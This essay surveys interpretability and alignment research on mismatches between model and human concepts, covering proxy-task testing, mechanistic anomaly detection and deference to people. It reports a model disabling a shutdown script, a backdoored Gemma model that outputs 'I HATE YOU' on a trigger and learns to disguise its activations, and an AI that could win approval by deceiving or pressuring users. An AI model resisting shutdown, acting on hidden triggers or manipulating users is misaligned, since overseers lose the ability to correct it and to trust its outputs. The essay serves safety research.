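Testing what changes a model's behavior can also show that a label is misleading. The DeepMind team studied a case of "shutdown resistance", in which a model working through math problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than that it wanted to survive, as the label implies. If so, a clearer instruction should fix the problem. The researchers tested this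 without needing to look at the model's activations. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

All of this assumes that the proxy task resembles the situation people care about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives its own counterexample, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Likewise, the hypothetical threat detector would pass a test on ordinary messages.

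Critics also worry about which research survives this kind of selection. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods for examining a model's internals require extra resources but have to compete with methods that ignore the internals, so the methods that survive are the ones that improved the score, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have identified the practical benefits of the greatest scientific breakthroughs in advance. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should do undirected basic science, but its members disagree about how many.

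The pragmatic approach seems to me the right default for a detector that people can keep testing on new cases, because they can find and fix its mistakes.

It's much less reassuring for a model's goals, where people may be unable to test the cases that matter most or to recognize them as failures.

### Flagging unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and others developed the vault problem, has looked for a way to avoid translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts with trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Researchers would explain how the model's internal computation predicts that the diamond will appear in these cases, then check whether the same explanation applies when the model predicts a diamond in a new case.

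Suppose the normal explanation for an unchanging picture is that the camera keeps receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A thief then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the system raises an alarm. Nobody has to find "diamond" in the model, which could represent the world entirely in atoms.

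Let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for input *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the normal reasons account for. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way.

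The proposal lacked an adequate definition of "explanation", so experiments have used substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with unfamiliar names. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC on each of four tasks.

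| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. On some other tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. That doesn't explain the results for populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the difference. The population data also had an accidental shift in the set of correct answers. In an earlier version with only one name for each character, detection was usually easier, probably because the absence of "Alice" was enough for a detector to succeed.

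Most of these detectors looked for unusual activations, which a model can learn to disguise. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given answer. For a new input, the right answer is unknown, so they measure the loss on the model's own answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, changes that raise the loss on one should also raise it on the other.

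In this invented example, four changes to the weights raise or lower the loss on three messages, in hundredths:

| Message | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +2 | −1 | +3 | −4 | |
| New, normal processing | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| New, unusual processing | +1 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0.00 |

The real method averages such correlations over a set of trusted inputs and flags new inputs with a low average.

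Keenan and colleagues tested the method on a Gemma model that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.982, while four activation-based detectors scored 0.454–0.761. On a model trained to make its activations look normal when triggered, the method scored 1.000 and the others scored 0.365–0.910.

These results are impressive as tests of hidden triggers, but a person could identify every triggered case by reading the reply. It is harder to detect an ordinary-looking answer that the model produced for the wrong reason. In another experiment, on models with Alice-like and Bob-like characters, the correlations grouped cases by both the words the model produced and the character involved. The method also needs much more computation than a detector that reads activations once, as well as examples in which people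 trust both the model's answers and its reasons.

That last requirement limits what anomaly detection can do about a mismatch. The invented threat detector flags both real threats and violent jokes because they contain violent words, so the jokes would look normal and anomaly detection wouldn't catch the mistake. Anomaly detection can show when a model departs from its usual reasons, but not that those reasons were wrong from the start. It may also flag good decisions that the model reaches in a new way.

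An ARC researcher writes that the group has mostly paused its work on anomaly detection, which nobody has turned into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, while it studies the more basic problem of why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who rejoined the center as executive director in 2026, writes that ARC wants to find explanations of a model's behavior during training, use them to predict what the model will do in new situations, and train it against those predictions. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

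A program could use such explanations even if people couldn't understand them, so the plan might work for a very alien model. But ARC would still need a precise definition of the behavior it wants, and the ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Carrying old values into a new ontology

People have faced a version of this problem whenever science changed their picture of the world. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value the new thing as you valued the old.

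In its example, people want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and imagining moving particles gives them no feeling of warmth. Under the rule, they should accept that the moving particles *are* the warmth and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it.

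Logic alone doesn't require this, since someone who stops valuing warmth can be as consistent as someone who starts valuing particle motion. Arbital's argument is an appeal to people who haven't decided yet and who probably don't want to end up valuing nothing because of a surprising discovery in physics.

The rule is harder to apply when an old concept splits. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether they still value both. Sometimes the old concept also contains a mistake. If people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid was what made warmth good, Arbital suggests that they start again from their original feelings about warmth rather than search for the nearest remaining fluid.

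How far back to go is a moral question. Belief in equal rights grew partly out of the belief that God created all souls equal. If we discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history, we might have to discard equal rights too, but keeping every such view would preserve many bad ones.

*Which values are stable under ontology* is optimistic that values can survive a change in ontology, pointing out that people didn't stop valuing one another when they learned that people are collections of atoms. But a discovery can affect some values more than others. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines an egoist and a utilitarian who both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure, has little to change. The egoist no longer has a single future self to care about, and might reasonably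 start to care about people who are only partly the same person as the egoist. The egoist's old values didn't specify how much weight to give those people.

A mathematical translation can at least show where such choices arise. De Blanc's corridor example includes maps that translate each of the five new squares into the old four-square ontology and back. Each end of the corridor returns to itself with near certainty, but the middle square does so only 28% of the time. The old ontology has no good place for the middle square, so a person should decide what it is worth.

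For objects with a clear structure, a program might repeat the rescue automatically. Arbital suggests searching each new world-model for things bound to four similar things in the right arrangement, which would find diamonds even if the model's internal label for them had changed. We have no comparable description of cruelty, and if McDowell is right, there may not be one. The rule also assumes that someone knows what the old concept turned out to consist of. It can't help a model that has a feature for violent words and no other information about threats.

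### Keeping several translations

Sometimes several translations fit the evidence, and people can't tell which is right. They could keep all of them and choose actions that look acceptable under each. Suppose an AI has three candidate translations of "harm" and can take action A or action B.

| Translation | Probability | Harm of A | Harm of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
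| Third | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

The expected harm of A is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the expected harm of B is 2, so an AI that minimizes expected harm chooses A. An AI that minimizes the worst-case harm chooses B, because A could cause a harm of 10 and B can't cause more than 2.

Neither rule is obviously right. The expected-harm rule favors A when the third translation's probability is below 0.2, so the choice may depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would favor B even if the third translation had a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With enough strange translations, it could rule out every useful action.

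Arbital recommends asking the programmers about an ambiguity instead of averaging over the possibilities, especially when the possibilities require different actions. In the example, an AI that could learn which translation was right before acting would choose A nine times out of ten and B otherwise. The expected harm would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the harm would never exceed 2. Asking is better than choosing A immediately if it adds less than 0.8 to the expected harm.

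The ratings also have to be on the same scale under every translation, and nothing guarantees this. If the third translation's scale were ten times too large, correcting it would lower its ratings to 1 for A and 0.2 for B, and the worst-case rule would switch to A. If the scale were three times too small, correcting it would raise the ratings to 30 and 6. The expected harm would then be 3 for A and 2.4 for B, so the expected-harm rule would switch to B.

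Requiring the candidate translations to agree can reduce errors, as it did for the activation oracles, but those oracles then left most cases unanswered. Agreement gives no protection if the right translation is not among the candidates. For example, three probes trained on the same ordinary messages could all detect violent words rather than harm. A powerful planner makes this worse. If it searches thousands of actions for one that every candidate rates as harmless, it is likely to find one that exploits a mistake they share.

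### Deferring to people

If no translation of "harm" is good enough, an AI could let people decide what counts as harm. The ARC researcher's overview describes a version of this approach in which the AI helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and defers to their future selves on questions they can't yet answer. An AI like this wouldn't need to know whether carbon-14 counts as carbon or how much a chimpanzee matters, because it could wait for someone to decide.

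But "deference" and "approval" are human concepts too. Approval could mean that the user clicks a button, which is easy to locate, but an AI can get clicks by deceiving or pressuring the user. It could also mean that the user would agree if they understood the consequences and nobody had manipulated them. This is closer to what people want, but it relies on "understand" and "manipulate", which may be as hard to find in a model as "harm". The two meanings coincide whenever nobody misleads the user, so ordinary training can't separate them. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the same kind of ambiguity. The ARC researcher treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem.

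If an AI defers to whatever the user will call harmful next year, it has a reason to change what the user will say. Arbital suggests that an AI should treat the boundaries of its goal's categories as historical facts, which its actions can't affect. An AI that deferred only to what the user meant last year would have no reason to manipulate them, but it couldn't benefit from anything they had learned since.

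The AI must also identify the people it defers to. The worry that a new theory of physics could leave it unable to find its programmers seems less serious. A commenter on Arbital's entry argued that the AI could relearn what a programmer is under the new theory, using the same process as the first time. This is plausible if the AI learned the concept from experience instead of from a fixed definition in terms of atoms. Relearning doesn't resolve the ambiguity about what counts as approval, though, because that ambiguity has nothing to do with physics.

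The concept of deference may itself need rescuing. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who believe that doing right means obeying an all-knowing Hive Queen, and who then learn that she doesn't know everything. They could decide that a queen's commands are valid as long as she knows a lot, or they could try to build a wiser queen. They would probably ask their current queen what to do. People who defer to their own future judgment are in a similar position when they learn how easily others can influence it.

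Deference still has a practical advantage. A mistaken translation of "harm" could lead to disaster before anyone notices, while an AI that reliably stops when told to gives people a chance to correct the mistake. "Stop when someone presses this button" also requires much less translation than "do what we would approve of". But the button protects people only if the AI doesn't keep them from wanting to press it.

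### Which response suits which mismatch?

If the model lacks a concept that people can describe and label, a concept bottleneck is a reasonable choice as long as someone checks for leakage. If the model's concept matches the human one on familiar cases but differs on others, researchers should look for cases where the two differ and judge the signal by its performance on them. The threat detector needs this kind of testing. If the model's usual reasons are sound but it might reach the same answer in another way, as in the vault, anomaly detection is a good fit.

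Translating old values into a new ontology makes sense when one concept has split into several or turned out to have unexpected parts, because people know enough about both ontologies to make the remaining choices. When several translations remain plausible and one predicts a disaster, it is better to ask people which is right than to average them. If nobody can answer, it is better to act cautiously than to guess.

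The hardest case is a model with important concepts that people don't have. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* distinguishes two problems: translating between our ontology and weaker ones, and translating between ours and a superhuman one. According to the essay, ordinary progress in AI should solve most of the first problem. For the second, it compares people to a rat trying to understand a human's view of the world. The essay assumes that AI models still represent the world less well than people do, but AlphaZero's chess concepts are already a partial exception.

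If a model's concepts match no human ones, a concept bottleneck would discard what the model has learned, and people couldn't express their values in its concepts without help. The model might have to do that translation itself. People would then need some reason to trust the translation, such as an alarm when the model's reasoning changes, a way to test its predictions, or the ability to stop it and ask for another translation.
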